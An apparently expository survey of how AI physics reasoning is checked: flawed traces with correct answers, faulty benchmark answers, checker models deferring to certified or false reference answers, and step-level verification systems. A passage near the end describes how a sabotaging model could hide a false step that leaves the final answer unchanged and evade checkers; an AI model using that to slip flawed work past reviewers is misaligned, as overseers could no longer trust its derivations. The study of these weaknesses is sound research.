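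Researchers trained small language models on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations. On problems of that size, correct answers and valid traces nearly always went together. On the hardest test problems, with 23 operations, 58% of the answers were correct, but 31.6% of those came with invalid traces. More than half of the invalid traces had flawless syntax and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. These resemble coherent errors, since a reader who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

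Puduppully and colleagues then shuffled a tenth of the words and symbols in each sentence of the training traces. A model trained on these traces did about as well as the original, getting 60% of the hardest problems right, although none of its own traces passed the check. So writing out a trace can help a model even if the trace is not a valid argument for the answer. The models are tiny and the problems artificial, so the percentages don't carry over to physics. But the experiments do show that the gap between correct answers and valid traces can widen when problems are harder than those a model trained on, which is where a physicist would most want to rely on the trace.

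### Rewarding correct answers in training

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several solutions to a problem, and training makes the text of the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, training reinforces every line of a successful solution, including any false ones. In the race against the hoop, a trace with k = 1/2 gets the same score as one with k = 2/5, so training does not favor the true value. Puduppully and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's published recipe rewards only correct answers and proper formatting, and that Kimi K1.5's relies largely on correct answers.

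Guo and colleagues blame this kind of training for the unsound reasoning they found. That is plausible, but they didn't compare against models trained another way, and the small models in the word-problem study produced invalid traces without any reward for answers. The grade-school comparison by Uesato and colleagues is more direct evidence, because models trained on answers alone made more wrong steps in reaching correct answers than models trained with feedback on the steps.

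Flawed reasoning can also spread through training data, because developers train new models on solutions written by older ones, and these can include flawed solutions with correct answers. Guo and colleagues say that 57.7% of their sample from OpenMathReasoning contains flaws, but their table lists 57.7% as the share of correct answers with sound reasoning. The flawed share would then be 42.3%, which is still a lot for a dataset that developers use as a source of worked examples.

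### Sound work marked wrong

Answer-only grading can also reject correct answers, either because the reference answer is wrong or because the grading program can't recognise a correct one. To measure how often this happens, Ansari and colleagues, most of them at Yale, ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 502 questions from four benchmarks and had physics PhD students review the 250 that the original graders rejected. For two of the benchmarks, the model had up to five attempts at each question, and the question counted as rejected only if every attempt failed.

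| Benchmark | Questions | Rejected | Faulty question or reference answer | Grader's error | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 502 | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Only 12 of the 250 rejections (4.8%) were attributed to model errors. Some of the faulty reference answers are easy to recognise on inspection. One HLE-Physics question asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ, neither of which can be negative, but the reference answer is −√2. The model's answer, 2 − √2, is correct.

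More than 12 of the 250 reviewed answers may have been wrong, because when a question was faulty, the reviewers blamed the question regardless of what the model had written. The reviewers also saw an AI-generated preliminary review of each case, which may have influenced them. Nobody reviewed the 252 accepted answers, so it is unknown how many of them had errors in their derivations.

The audit also produced much higher scores, but they are not comparable with the original ones. On HLE-Physics, the reviewers discarded 86 faulty questions, all of them questions on which the model's answer had been rejected. Faulty questions on which the model's answer happened to match the reference stayed in the set. In the audit run, GPT-5.6 Sol had 104 accepted answers out of 202, or 51%. Discarding the 86 questions raises that to 104 out of 116, or 90%, without changing a single answer. Ansari and colleagues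 report a lower corrected score of 78.7%, averaged over four fresh attempts, but it comes from the same 116 questions.

The CritPt scores mentioned earlier, 32.3% originally and 87.5% after correction, aren't directly comparable either. The original score covers all 70 problems and uses the official answers, which are not public. The corrected score covers only the problems the auditors kept, and it uses answers they derived themselves and a different judge. Before any repairs, the model scored 82.6% on the 56 problems they examined. So most of the gap comes from changing the answers, the judge and the selection of problems, and outsiders can't determine how much each contributed. CMT-Benchmark allows a better comparison, because the auditors kept 49 of its 50 questions and used the same judge throughout. Its score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% after they repaired 29 questions.

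### When the experts' answers are wrong

Even new problems written by leading researchers can have wrong reference answers. Chandra and colleagues asked experts for the hardest problems they could supply, each with an unpublished solution. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra seemed to fail several of them at first, but when the experts rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors. After they corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every such case, which brought its score to 49 out of 50 with web search allowed.

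Chandra and colleagues don't say how many solutions were faulty. A Chinese-language news report, unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026), puts the score before the corrections at almost 90%, which would suggest four or five. It also reports that Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote one of the faulty solutions. Karch now has the model check one of his old papers every day and says it raises objections to nearly all of them.

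A disagreement over a number that is hard to guess is therefore useful, because it means that somebody has made a mistake and tells the experts where to look. Agreement is weaker evidence. The paper describes no second look at solutions that matched from the start, and some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems. An expert and a model could share an error and still agree. (The study of 237 physics traces also ran into faulty reference answers, which the next section takes up.)

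### When checking the answer is enough

The main argument for grading only the final answer is that a false step in a long calculation usually changes the result. In Chandra and colleagues' test, GLM 5.3 made a sign error early in a group of linked problems and carried it through the rest. GLM and Gemini 3.8 Flash also applied formulas for a five-dimensional spacetime to a problem about a four-dimensional one. Every later line can follow consistently from errors like these, but the final numbers were wrong, so the grader caught them without reading the reasoning traces.

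This makes answer-only grading a good way to compare models on calculations whose answers are specific, hard to guess and absent from the literature. It also gives physicists a rough idea of how often to trust a model's answer to a similar problem, though 49 correct answers in a single run of 50 are statistically compatible with a true error rate of about 10%. The case for answer-only grading is much weaker for yes-or-no questions, as the race with the hoop illustrates, and for answers simple enough to guess.

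Grading by the final answer fails when the physicist needs the derivation. *PHYRD*, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, therefore scores each part of a problem against its own criteria, and a correct final expression isn't enough to earn the mark. One problem gives the rule for how a graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity, interacts with other particles, and the solver has to derive a known theorem from that rule. Any valid derivation counts, but it must handle the conventions and the conditions under which the result holds.

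Grading a derivation against written criteria exposes failures that an answer key could miss. Of the 31 parts that GPT-5.6 Sol got wrong when deriving published results, 20 had incomplete or unsupported arguments, including results stated without the derivation that the problem asked for. But somebody has to write the criteria and decide whether an unfamiliar argument meets them, so this grading takes more work and is less certain than comparing two numbers.

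Grading against a reference answer also requires that someone already has one. Chandra and colleagues point out that a concrete calculation with a checkable answer appears only late in research, after physicists have built a theory and chosen a question to answer with it. When GPT-5 proposed the criterion in Hsu's paper, there was no reference answer to compare it with.

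## Whether a known answer helps a checker find the error

Researchers usually test checkers on problems with known answers, and they often show the checker the answer too. A checker who knows that the rolling sphere should reach 3.13 m/s can see that a trace ending in 3.02 m/s is wrong and look for the cause, but could also stop after comparing the two numbers. Yeadon and colleagues designed their study of 237 physics traces to separate these effects. They found that a trusted answer makes checkers much better at noticing that a trace contains an error when its conclusion is wrong, but no better when its conclusion is correct. It also makes them somewhat better at locating errors.

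### The questions and the labels

The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, the benchmark that also supplied HLE-Physics. According to *Humanity’s Last Exam* (2025), it has 2,500 questions by experts in dozens of subjects, and its designers meant it to be the last closed-ended academic test of its kind. Yeadon and colleagues started with 228 physics questions and removed those that needed an image, were multiple-choice or tested only recall.

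Of the 99 remaining questions, 16 had an incorrect or unphysical reference answer. The researchers reported these to the organizers and graded the traces against corrected answers. Ansari and colleagues found a higher rate in the same benchmark, but they also counted ambiguous questions as faulty.

Nine of the 99 questions went into a pilot, and the researchers later dropped 11 more that were badly posed or had several defensible answers. One dropped question, on metal fatigue, depended on a maximum number of load cycles that it didn't give. The official answer assumed ten million, though one million is an equally standard choice. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted the remaining 79. Nobody planted errors in the traces, so the mistakes are the models' own.

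Each trace then needed one label for whether its final answer was correct and another for its first false step. Physicists labeled 174 of the 237 traces. Separately, two AI models labeled all 237 through a debate. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed labels, GPT-5.5 criticized them, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also labeled each trace from scratch, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing everything. The lead author merged the physicists' and the models' labels and settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label.

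Under the rule described earlier, the first false step need not be the one that makes the answer wrong. In one training example, a body starts at height R, but step 2 gives the height as 2R, and the trace uses 2R from then on. Step 7 contains a separate mistake that determines the numerical answer. Step 2, a coherent error, is still the first false step.

Before the main study, six annotators watched a training video and independently labeled 18 traces. The table shows how often pairs of these annotators agreed, alongside how often the physicists and the AI debate agreed in the main study.

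| Who is compared | Is the final answer correct? | Is there an error? | Exact step of the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of annotators in the pilot | 93.0% | 85.9% | 43.4% |
| Physicists and AI debate, main study | 95.6% | 79.3% | 51.4% |

People mostly agreed on whether a trace contained an error, but they agreed on its location only about half the time. In the main study, chance would give 15.1% agreement on the step. Often either of two neighboring steps could equally well be called the first false one, and the pilot group disagreed most about approaches that a model had tried and abandoned. Even a careful physicist would often name a different step from the official one, so the ceiling on a checker's localization score is well below 100%.

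In the pilot, annotators also judged the coherence of each trace. They gave the same verdict 92.2% of the time, so the researchers dropped the question. As a result, the data do not separate coherent errors from errors that contradict something else on the page.

The final labels divide the traces into 130 that are sound, 83 with a wrong answer, and 24 with a correct answer but an error in the derivation. Those 24 make up about 16% of the 154 traces with correct answers. The share of unsound reasoning was much higher in the competition mathematics described earlier, where readers also rejected unproved claims.

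### Reading with and without the answer

Eight checker models, from comparatively weak ones such as Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, evaluated the traces. Each checker had to determine whether the trace contained an error, identify the first false step and give a one-sentence reason. The conditions differed in the information the checker received, and the scores are averages over all eight checkers.

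| Condition | What the checker sees | Balanced accuracy | Exact localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | The problem and the whole trace | 0.637 | 0.261 |
| Unverified answer | The same, plus the reference answer with a warning that it may be wrong | 0.712 | 0.291 |
| Certified answer | The same, but with the reference answer described as known to be correct | 0.796 | 0.379 |
| Certified after a first verdict | Its own verdict from the no-answer condition, then the certified answer | 0.783 | 0.418 |
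| One step at a time | The problem and the trace up to the current step, with no answer | 0.614 | 0.196 |

A certified answer clearly improved the average checker's verdicts, but the choice of checker mattered more. Without the answer, DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 94.5% of traces and scored 0.525, barely above chance. Fable 5, also without it, scored 0.844, higher than the average checker scored with the answer.

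Localization improved less, and part of the gain came from checkers flagging more traces, since a checker can't name the right step in a trace that it passes. But checkers also got better at choosing the step: their score rose from 0.199 without an answer to 0.306 with a certified one, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. In the 19 traces where the physicists' choice of first false step matched both the AI debate's choice and the final label, exact localization rose from 0.382 to 0.632. These are probably the clearest errors, but the result suggests that a known answer can help a checker locate an error as well as detect one.

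When given the certified answer, checkers also placed flags after the true first error more often (34.7% of flawed traces, up from 20.9%). This would be expected if checkers worked backward from the wrong conclusion and stopped too soon, but the experiment can't confirm that explanation.

Splitting the traces by group reveals where the improvement in verdicts came from:

| Group | Flagged without an answer | Flagged with a certified answer |
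|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 65.3% | 95.1% |
| Correct-answer error | 52.1% | 43.8% |
| Sound | 34.5% | 24.3% |

Checkers flagged nearly all the traces with wrong answers once they could compare each trace's conclusion with the known answer. Skill at reading derivations hardly mattered for this task. Qwen3-32B, which was close to chance without an answer, flagged 96.2% of these traces, and Fable 5 flagged 98.8%.

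In the other two groups, checkers flagged fewer traces when they had the certified answer. They raised fewer false alarms on sound traces, but the share of traces with correct-answer errors that they flagged also fell, from 52.1% to 43.8%, although the prompt warned them that a correct answer can follow a false step. That fall could be due to chance, because the group is so small. Among traces with correct answers, checkers remained bad at telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning, with average balanced accuracy rising only from 0.586 to 0.597.

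The same thing happened when checkers had to commit to a verdict before seeing the certified answer. Of the traces they had passed, they then flagged 93.8% of those with wrong answers but only 18.0% of those with correct-answer errors. They also withdrew some correct flags. Models often change their verdicts when asked to reconsider, so in a control the checkers were asked to reconsider without seeing the answer. Compared with the control, revealing the answer raised the rate of withdrawn flags by 41 percentage points on sound traces, where the flags were false alarms, and by 19 points on traces with correct-answer errors, where withdrawing a flag discards a real finding. Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B withdrew flags at about the same rate on both kinds of trace, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at keeping the correct ones.

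### What the correct-answer errors were

Most of the 24 correct-answer errors were harmless. Eight were in approaches the model abandoned or claims it later corrected. Seven were side remarks the answer didn't need. Another seven were mistakes in numbers or algebra that didn't change the result. For example, one model put the same wrong factor into two parts of a calculation, but the factor was always 1 or −1, so its square was 1.

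The argument for the answer failed in only two traces. In one, the question asked which group of parameters in a model of a violin changes when a mute is fitted to the bridge, and whether the last parameter in the group goes up or down. The solver answered "down" because an amplitude decreases, but the last parameter was a resonance frequency. That frequency also goes down, because the mute adds mass, so the answer was correct.

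The other question, from a theory with extra dimensions of space, was how many of a certain set of values lie below 14. The solver argued that every nonzero value occurs twice, which would put zero and two equal values below 14. The two nonzero values are actually different, about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the solver's count of three was right. If the limit had been 11.8, the same argument would have given the wrong count.

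This weakens the comparison between the groups. A checker that passes a trace with a corrected slip has broken the labeling rule, but it may not have misled anyone using the result. The labels are also less certain here than elsewhere, because the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24. GPT-5.5 and an older version of Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two-thirds of the traces that the AI debate labeled, so the debaters may have shared some of the writers' mistakes.

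The eight checkers flagged the two traces with serious errors in 14 of 16 verdicts when they weren't given an answer, and in 9 of 16 when they were given the certified answer. The drop is consistent with the worry that a known answer makes checkers more likely to miss serious errors, but two traces are too few to estimate how often they miss one when the final answer is correct.

### A rule that reads no reasoning

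A checker given the certified answer can score well without examining the derivation. For example, a rule that flags every trace with a wrong final answer and passes the rest catches 83 of the 107 flawed traces (a sensitivity of 0.776) and passes every sound one (a specificity of 1). Its balanced accuracy is 0.888.

The rule's score is higher than the 0.796 that checkers averaged with the certified answer, and higher than any checker scored without it. But the rule finds none of the 24 errors in traces with correct answers, and it never identifies a faulty step, so a high balanced accuracy in this kind of test is not evidence that a checker has read the reasoning. The score also depends on the mix of traces. If half of the flawed traces had correct answers, the rule would score only 0.75.

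### Certifying a false answer

The groups differ in more than their final answers, because an error that ruins the answer may also be easier to see than a corrected slip. To rule this out, the researchers kept each trace fixed and changed only the answer they certified. They ran this test on seven of the checkers, leaving out Kimi K3 because its settings make its verdicts vary more between runs.

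They first took 82 traces with wrong answers and gave the checkers a false certificate, which said that each trace's own wrong answer was known to be correct. The derivations still contained the same errors, but their conclusions now matched the certificate. Checkers flagged roughly three in ten of these traces, a rate 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true certificate and 38.9 points lower than when checkers saw no answer at all. The false certificate therefore led checkers to pass many traces whose errors they could detect unaided.

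The researchers then took 50 sound traces with correct answers and certified a false answer for each. Checkers flagged 58.0 percentage points more of these traces with the false answer than with the true one. The table gives each checker's change in percentage points. The number of traces varies slightly because a few verdicts are missing.

| Checker | Flawed traces flagged, compared with the true certificate | Flawed traces flagged, compared with no answer | Sound traces flagged, compared with the true certificate |
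|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −19.5 | −18.3 | +20.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | −56.1 | −23.2 | +45.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | −74.4 | −24.4 | +72.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −81.5 | −58.5 | +66.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −79.3 | −26.8 | +72.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −72.0 | −57.3 | +63.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −78.7 | −64.1 | +65.8 |

Higher unaided accuracy did not protect a checker from doing worse on flawed traces when given an answer. Fable 5 had the best balanced accuracy without an answer, yet it fell furthest below its unaided level on these traces. It had the most room to fall because it had been finding most of the errors. When the certificate changed, Fable 5 switched from a flag to a pass on 63 of 80 flawed traces and never from a pass to a flag. DeepSeek V4 Flash changed least, but only because it flags nearly everything.

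This test is stronger evidence than the comparison between groups because it uses many more traces, and the errors in them come with wrong answers, so harmless side remarks can't explain the result. It also suggests that when an expert's reference answer shares the model's mistake, a checker that relies on the reference will tend to pass the trace.

Yeadon and colleagues point out that trusting a certified answer can be rational. The checkers had no reason to think that the researchers were lying to them. In the paper's data, 45% of all traces contain an error, but only 16% of traces with a correct answer do. A checker that relies on the certified answer should therefore assign a lower probability of error to a trace that agrees with it. It should also flag every trace that disagrees, because a derivation with a wrong conclusion must contain an error.

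But that defense applies only to the verdict on the whole trace. When checkers newly flagged a sound trace, they blamed a step inside the derivation in 82.9% of cases, although none of those steps was false. The response format called for a step and a reason, which encouraged this. A physicist who received such a report would still see a specific objection to a correct step, with no sign that the objection came from the certificate.

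Models don't always defer to a reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that when researchers replaced the correct reference answers to factual questions with different ones, even strong models often ignored the replacements and graded by what they had learned in training. One model marked the answer "Lando Norris" as incorrect although it matched the reference. A model may reject a wrong reference when it is confident of a fact, but accept one when disagreeing would require working through a hard derivation. If so, checkers would be most likely to trust a wrong reference on the problems where people most need their help. Neither study tests this directly.

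### Marking exams with a false solution

Some of the same physicists had already found that models defer to a reference solution when they mark exams. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark 1,151 answers to questions from British school exams and university textbooks. GPT-3.5 had written the answers, and three human markers provided the marks for comparison. The models marked each answer without a solution, with the correct solution, and with a deliberately false one. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false solutions by altering the correct ones in simple ways, such as flipping a sign, doubling the main number or changing it by a factor of ten.

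The researchers measured how far each model's marks were from the human marks, as a share of the marks available.

| Marker | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1% | 8.3% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0% | 6.5% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.2% | 7.0% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.5% | 11.2% | 36.9% |
| Grok 4.1 | 11.2% | 10.1% | 38.4% |

Every model marked better with the correct solution than with none, and much worse with a false one. On five questions worth several marks, all five models gave zero to an answer that human markers had given full marks. Even with a false solution, the models tended to give better answers higher marks than worse ones.

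A correct solution helped mostly by exposing wrong answers that looked plausible. The number of answers that received zero from the human markers but full marks from all five models fell from 13 to 2 when the models had a correct solution. But the number of fully correct answers that all five models marked zero rose from 9 to 12, possibly because the models marked down rounding or wording that differed from the solution's.

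These results are weaker evidence about long derivations than the later study's. Most of the questions were worth only one or two marks, so there was little reasoning to check. The prompt also required the models to mark strictly by comparison with the solution, though it allowed credit for other methods that were clearly correct. The models therefore deferred to the solution partly because they were following instructions.

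Reasoning before giving a mark had mixed effects on how much DeepSeek's models deferred to a false solution. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to think step by step cut its error when given a false solution from 36.9% to 25.3%. But DeepSeek-Reasoner, which reasons before every reply, had an error of 39.1%, slightly worse than DeepSeek-V3.2 without that instruction. It may have used the extra reasoning to compare the answer with the false solution in more detail.

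### Reading one step at a time

A checker that monitors a model as it works has to judge each step before seeing the final answer. To imitate this, Yeadon and colleagues showed the checkers each trace one step at a time and asked whether the newest step introduced an error, flagging the whole trace after a single yes. The checkers performed worse in this condition than in any other, on both measures.

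False alarms add up across steps, so a checker that wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps will flag about 40% of sound ten-step traces. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82% of the sound traces in this condition, which would make it useless for deciding when to interrupt a model. Fable 5, the strongest checker, largely avoided this problem and passed 96.7% of the sound traces.

Checkers also failed to flag more of the flawed traces, 42.2% compared with 38.3% when they could read the whole trace without an answer. They could no longer see the later steps, where a strange result can reveal an earlier mistake. The prompt probably also made coherent errors harder to catch, because it told checkers to assume that someone had already checked the earlier steps. A checker that overlooked the false step would then have had no reason to object to the later ones.

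The condition changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each change hurt. It also isn't evidence against step-by-step review in general, because methods designed for it can combine the verdicts on single steps more carefully instead of treating one objection as decisive.

### How to test a checker

The study's practical advice is to test checkers with and without the reference answer, and to include trials in which the certified answer is false. Researchers should also report how many errors a checker catches in derivations with correct final answers, and how often it correctly identifies the step containing the error. A single overall score can hide both figures, as the rule that doesn't use the reasoning shows.

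Such a test needs more traces like the one for the violin question, in which a flawed argument reaches the correct answer. The study had only two among 237. Researchers could collect more by choosing questions whose answers are insensitive to mistakes, such as counts and comparisons, but someone would have to read many solutions with correct answers closely to find the flawed ones.

A test of this kind would still cover only honest mistakes. None of the models in the study was trying to hide anything, and Yeadon and colleagues caution that their figures do not bound how well checkers would detect deliberate sabotage. A model sabotaging a derivation would have good reason to choose a false step that leaves the final answer unchanged. Checkers given a certified answer flagged fewer than half of the traces with such errors, even though the errors were not deliberately hidden.

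## Checking a derivation one step at a time

Decomposition means splitting a derivation into parts small enough to check separately. A physicist who can't judge forty pages at once can still judge one substitution, and a checker too weak to solve the problem may still be able to check whether a formula applies. Checking the steps requires no reference answer, so in principle it can find errors that don't change the final answer. Step-by-step reading did badly in the study of 237 physics traces, but better procedures exist.

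### The argument for decomposition

The argument that step-by-step checking is enough has four premises:

1. The derivation states every step it relies on.
2. A checker can judge each step from the problem and the earlier steps.
3. If every step is right, the conclusion follows.
4. The checker's mistakes on single steps don't add up to an unreliable verdict on the whole.

The last two probably fail most often, but none of the four holds automatically.

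Physicists and models both leave out steps that seem routine. A checker can fill the gaps itself, but then it is partly checking its own work. Suppose a trace goes straight from "the sphere rolls down the ramp" to v = √(10gh/7). A checker that fills in the correct moment of inertia will pass this step, even if the solver reached the result through two errors that cancel.

A step can also depend on context far from it in the text. For example, the pendulum formula T = 2π√(L/g) holds only for small swings. If the formula appears on page 2 of a trace and the pendulum's 90-degree release angle appears only on page 20, a checker that sees only neighboring lines may pass both pages. Showing the checker everything written so far helps, but it must then read the long text that decomposition was meant to avoid.

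A conclusion may not follow even when every line of the derivation is true. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an olympiad proof in which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a number as a whole number plus a fraction and then treated only one of the possible cases. The proof covered odd whole numbers with a fraction of at least 2/3 but ignored even ones with a fraction below 1/3, so it would be incomplete even if the work on the first case were flawless. A checker model, Seed-OSS-36B, passed the proof.

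Similarly, small errors from approximations can compound. A checker might reasonably accept any one approximation that raises the result by 1%, but thirty of them together raise it by 35%. And in Hsu's paper, the criterion was derived correctly but tested the wrong property. One remedy is to add a final checklist item on whether the steps together answer the question. Checking that item requires understanding the whole derivation, so splitting the derivation into steps doesn't make it easier.

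### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose a checker wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent. It passes a sound 30-step derivation only if it passes every step, which happens with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55. So it flags about 45% of sound derivations of this length. The table gives the share for other lengths and error rates.

| Sound steps wrongly flagged | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
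|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |

To flag no more than a tenth of sound 30-step derivations, a checker whose mistakes are independent can be wrong on at most 0.35% of sound steps. In practice its mistakes may cluster, for instance on derivations in an unfamiliar notation, and it would then flag fewer sound derivations at the same error rate per step. If a checker was wrong on 2% of sound steps and all its mistakes fell on the same few derivations, it would flag close to 2% of sound derivations.

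A checker has several chances to find a mistake in a derivation with several unrelated errors, but only one chance when the error is coherent, meaning that the later steps follow correctly from one false step. Splitting those later steps more finely wouldn't help the checker find the error, and it would create more opportunities for false alarms.

### Strictness and repeated votes

Many checkers score each step and flag those that score below a threshold chosen by the user. A higher threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. Reducing both missed errors and false alarms requires a better checker.

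In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed how strict a checker is by altering its internal state. When a language model reviews a solution paragraph by paragraph, its internal state at the break before each paragraph already inclines it to accept or reject the next step. Shifting that state toward rejection reduced the number of flawed solutions accepted by Qwen3-8B by up to a third. Shifting it toward acceptance reduced the number of solutions wrongly rejected by up to 57%. Applying either shift to every solution made the other kind of mistake more common.

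This also suggests that a checker's stated reasons can justify a verdict it was already likely to give. In one example, the solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. The checker repeated this arithmetic and approved it. After the shift toward strictness, it redid the sum and got the correct answer, x + 59. So an explanation beside each step does not prove that the checker recalculated anything.

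Another way to adjust strictness is to ask for several verdicts on each step and combine them. The table assumes that the verdicts are independent and that each one wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, catches an easy error 80% of the time, and catches a hard one 30% of the time.

| Rule for flagging a step | Sound 30-step derivations flagged | Easy errors caught | Hard errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
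| One verdict | 45% | 80% | 30% |
| At least one of three objects | 84% | 99% | 66% |
| At least two of three object | 3% | 90% | 22% |
| All three object | 0.02% | 51% | 3% |

Majority voting almost eliminates the false alarms, but it makes the checker less likely to catch any error that it catches less than half the time with a single verdict, and those are the errors people most need help with. Real votes follow a similar pattern. On the Hard2Verify problems, a version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before answering passed 78.6% of sound solutions with one verdict and 92.1% with a majority of eight. The share of flawed solutions in which it named the right step rose only from 18.0% to 18.8%.

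Letting the checker think for longer improves its judgments more than taking a majority vote among quick verdicts. When Pandit and colleagues moved the model gpt-oss-20B from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest, its score for judging steps rose from 59.7 to 70.9 out of 100. Majority votes among up to 16 quick verdicts hardly improved on a single one. The researchers suggest that a checker needs to work through steps in order, so repeated quick readings can't replace a careful one.

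### Reviewing each step with the earlier ones assumed correct

*Mastering Olympiad-Level Physics with Artificial Intelligence* (Jian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes LOCA, a system from Peking University that takes an olympiad physics problem and a model's draft solution and returns a revised solution. LOCA first extracts the variables, constraints and goals from the problem. It then rewrites the draft as a longer chain of steps, each with a principle and a derivation. The principle is the law, identity or condition that justifies the step, and the derivation applies it.

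One reviewer checks the principle behind each step and another checks the derivation. Both assume that everything before the step is correct. A step passes only if both reviewers accept it, and the solution passes only if every step does. Any objections go back to the model for another revision. Because single verdicts are unreliable, the loop ends only after a set number of consecutive passes or after too many failures.

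Separating each principle from its application is well suited to catching coherent errors. In the sphere trace, "a solid sphere has a moment of inertia of ½MR²" would be listed as a principle, so a reviewer would have to check whether it is true, not just whether step 4 uses it properly. The reviewer also assumes the earlier steps are correct, which keeps one error from producing objections to every later line. But LOCA's tests used the same model as writer and reviewer, so the reviewer could accept a false claim about physics that the writer believed.

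On the theory paper of the 2025 Chinese Physics Olympiad, LOCA raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 282 to 313 out of 320. The best human contestant scored 204. The best simple alternative to LOCA, giving the model worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, scored 302. LOCA's lead was therefore 11 points on a single exam of seven problems. On the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, with the figures replaced by written descriptions, LOCA scored 28.6 out of 30, compared with 26.4 for the model alone.

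These scores measure the finished solutions, not how many errors the reviewers caught or how many sound steps they flagged. A false alarm in LOCA leads to an unnecessary revision instead of a rejection, which is less serious, although a revision can introduce a new error. False alarms could still keep the loop from ending when solutions are long. At the 2% false-alarm rate from before, a sound 30-step solution would pass three reviews in a row only 16% of the time.

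### Comparing formulas with a reference solution

*PRISM-Physics* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) represents a reference solution as a graph of formulas, with arrows from each formula to those derived from it. Its scoring method takes this graph and a student's or model's solution and returns a score between 0 and 1, without asking a model to judge the solution.

A program extracts the formulas from the solution and looks for equivalents in the graph. To compare two equations, it gives random values to all the variables but one, solves both for the remaining variable, and repeats the test several times. A match earns credit for the formula and for everything it depends on in the reference solution, so a solver can skip routine algebra without losing marks.

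For the sphere, the reference graph might contain six formulas: energy conservation, the rolling condition, the moment of inertia, the spin energy 1/5 Mv², the total Mgh = 7/10 Mv², and the speed √(10gh/7). The trace that uses the cylinder's moment of inertia matches only the first two, so it scores 2/6. Unlike answer-only grading, this score reflects how much of the solution was right.

The solver whose two wrong fractions cancel gets the right final speed, so the program gives credit for all six formulas, including the moment of inertia that the solver got wrong. Every formula in a PRISM-Physics graph must lead to a final answer, so any solution that gets all the final answers right receives full marks, whatever else it contains. The method is useful for giving partial credit to solutions with wrong answers, but it can't detect errors in solutions whose final answers are all right.

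Zhao and colleagues compared the scores with those of human experts on 70 solutions. On a scale where 1 means that two graders rank the solutions identically and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated, the graph method's agreement with the experts was modest, at 0.346. An AI judge reached 0.294, but it was at a disadvantage because it could only mark a solution right or wrong.

The method also needs a correct reference solution, and an audit by Ansari and colleagues showed that PRISM-Physics doesn't always have one. A solver who takes a different valid route and makes an error near the end may match almost nothing in the graph.

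### Strict review of research-level proofs

The test closest to research work comes from mathematics. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, built a system that takes a written proof and returns a verdict and a file on each step. Experts had already judged the proofs used in the test, which were AI attempts at problems from FirstProof, a challenge set by research mathematicians.

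The system has to write out the inference in every step in more detail. It lists what the step takes from the proof itself, what it takes from the literature, and what is too elementary to need support. Each outside result needs a proof or a precise citation, and the system has to confirm that the result's conditions hold. A step counts as verified only when everything that needs support has it.

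To call a step flawed, the system has to point to a definite fault, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem, and then reconsider whether the fault is real. Being unable to justify the step is not enough. Steps it can neither verify nor refute stay open, and if five further passes bring no progress, it rejects the proof. It is also forbidden to replace the original inference with a better one, so that it doesn't repair the argument it is supposed to judge.

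Sun compared this with simpler ways of using closely related models on 11 valid and 10 flawed proofs. A rejection counted as correct only if it identified a step that was wrong. The counts are averages over three runs.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs rejected (of 10) | Total correct (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, GPT-5.4 | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Whole proof, Codex 5.4 | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
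| One sentence at a time, Codex 5.4 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Strict step-level review | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Strict review caught all ten flawed proofs, one more than plain sentence-by-sentence reading, but it also rejected one more valid proof, so both methods judged the same number of proofs correctly. The two methods may differ only in strictness. With only ten flawed proofs in the sample, strict review's true miss rate could still be as high as about 26%.

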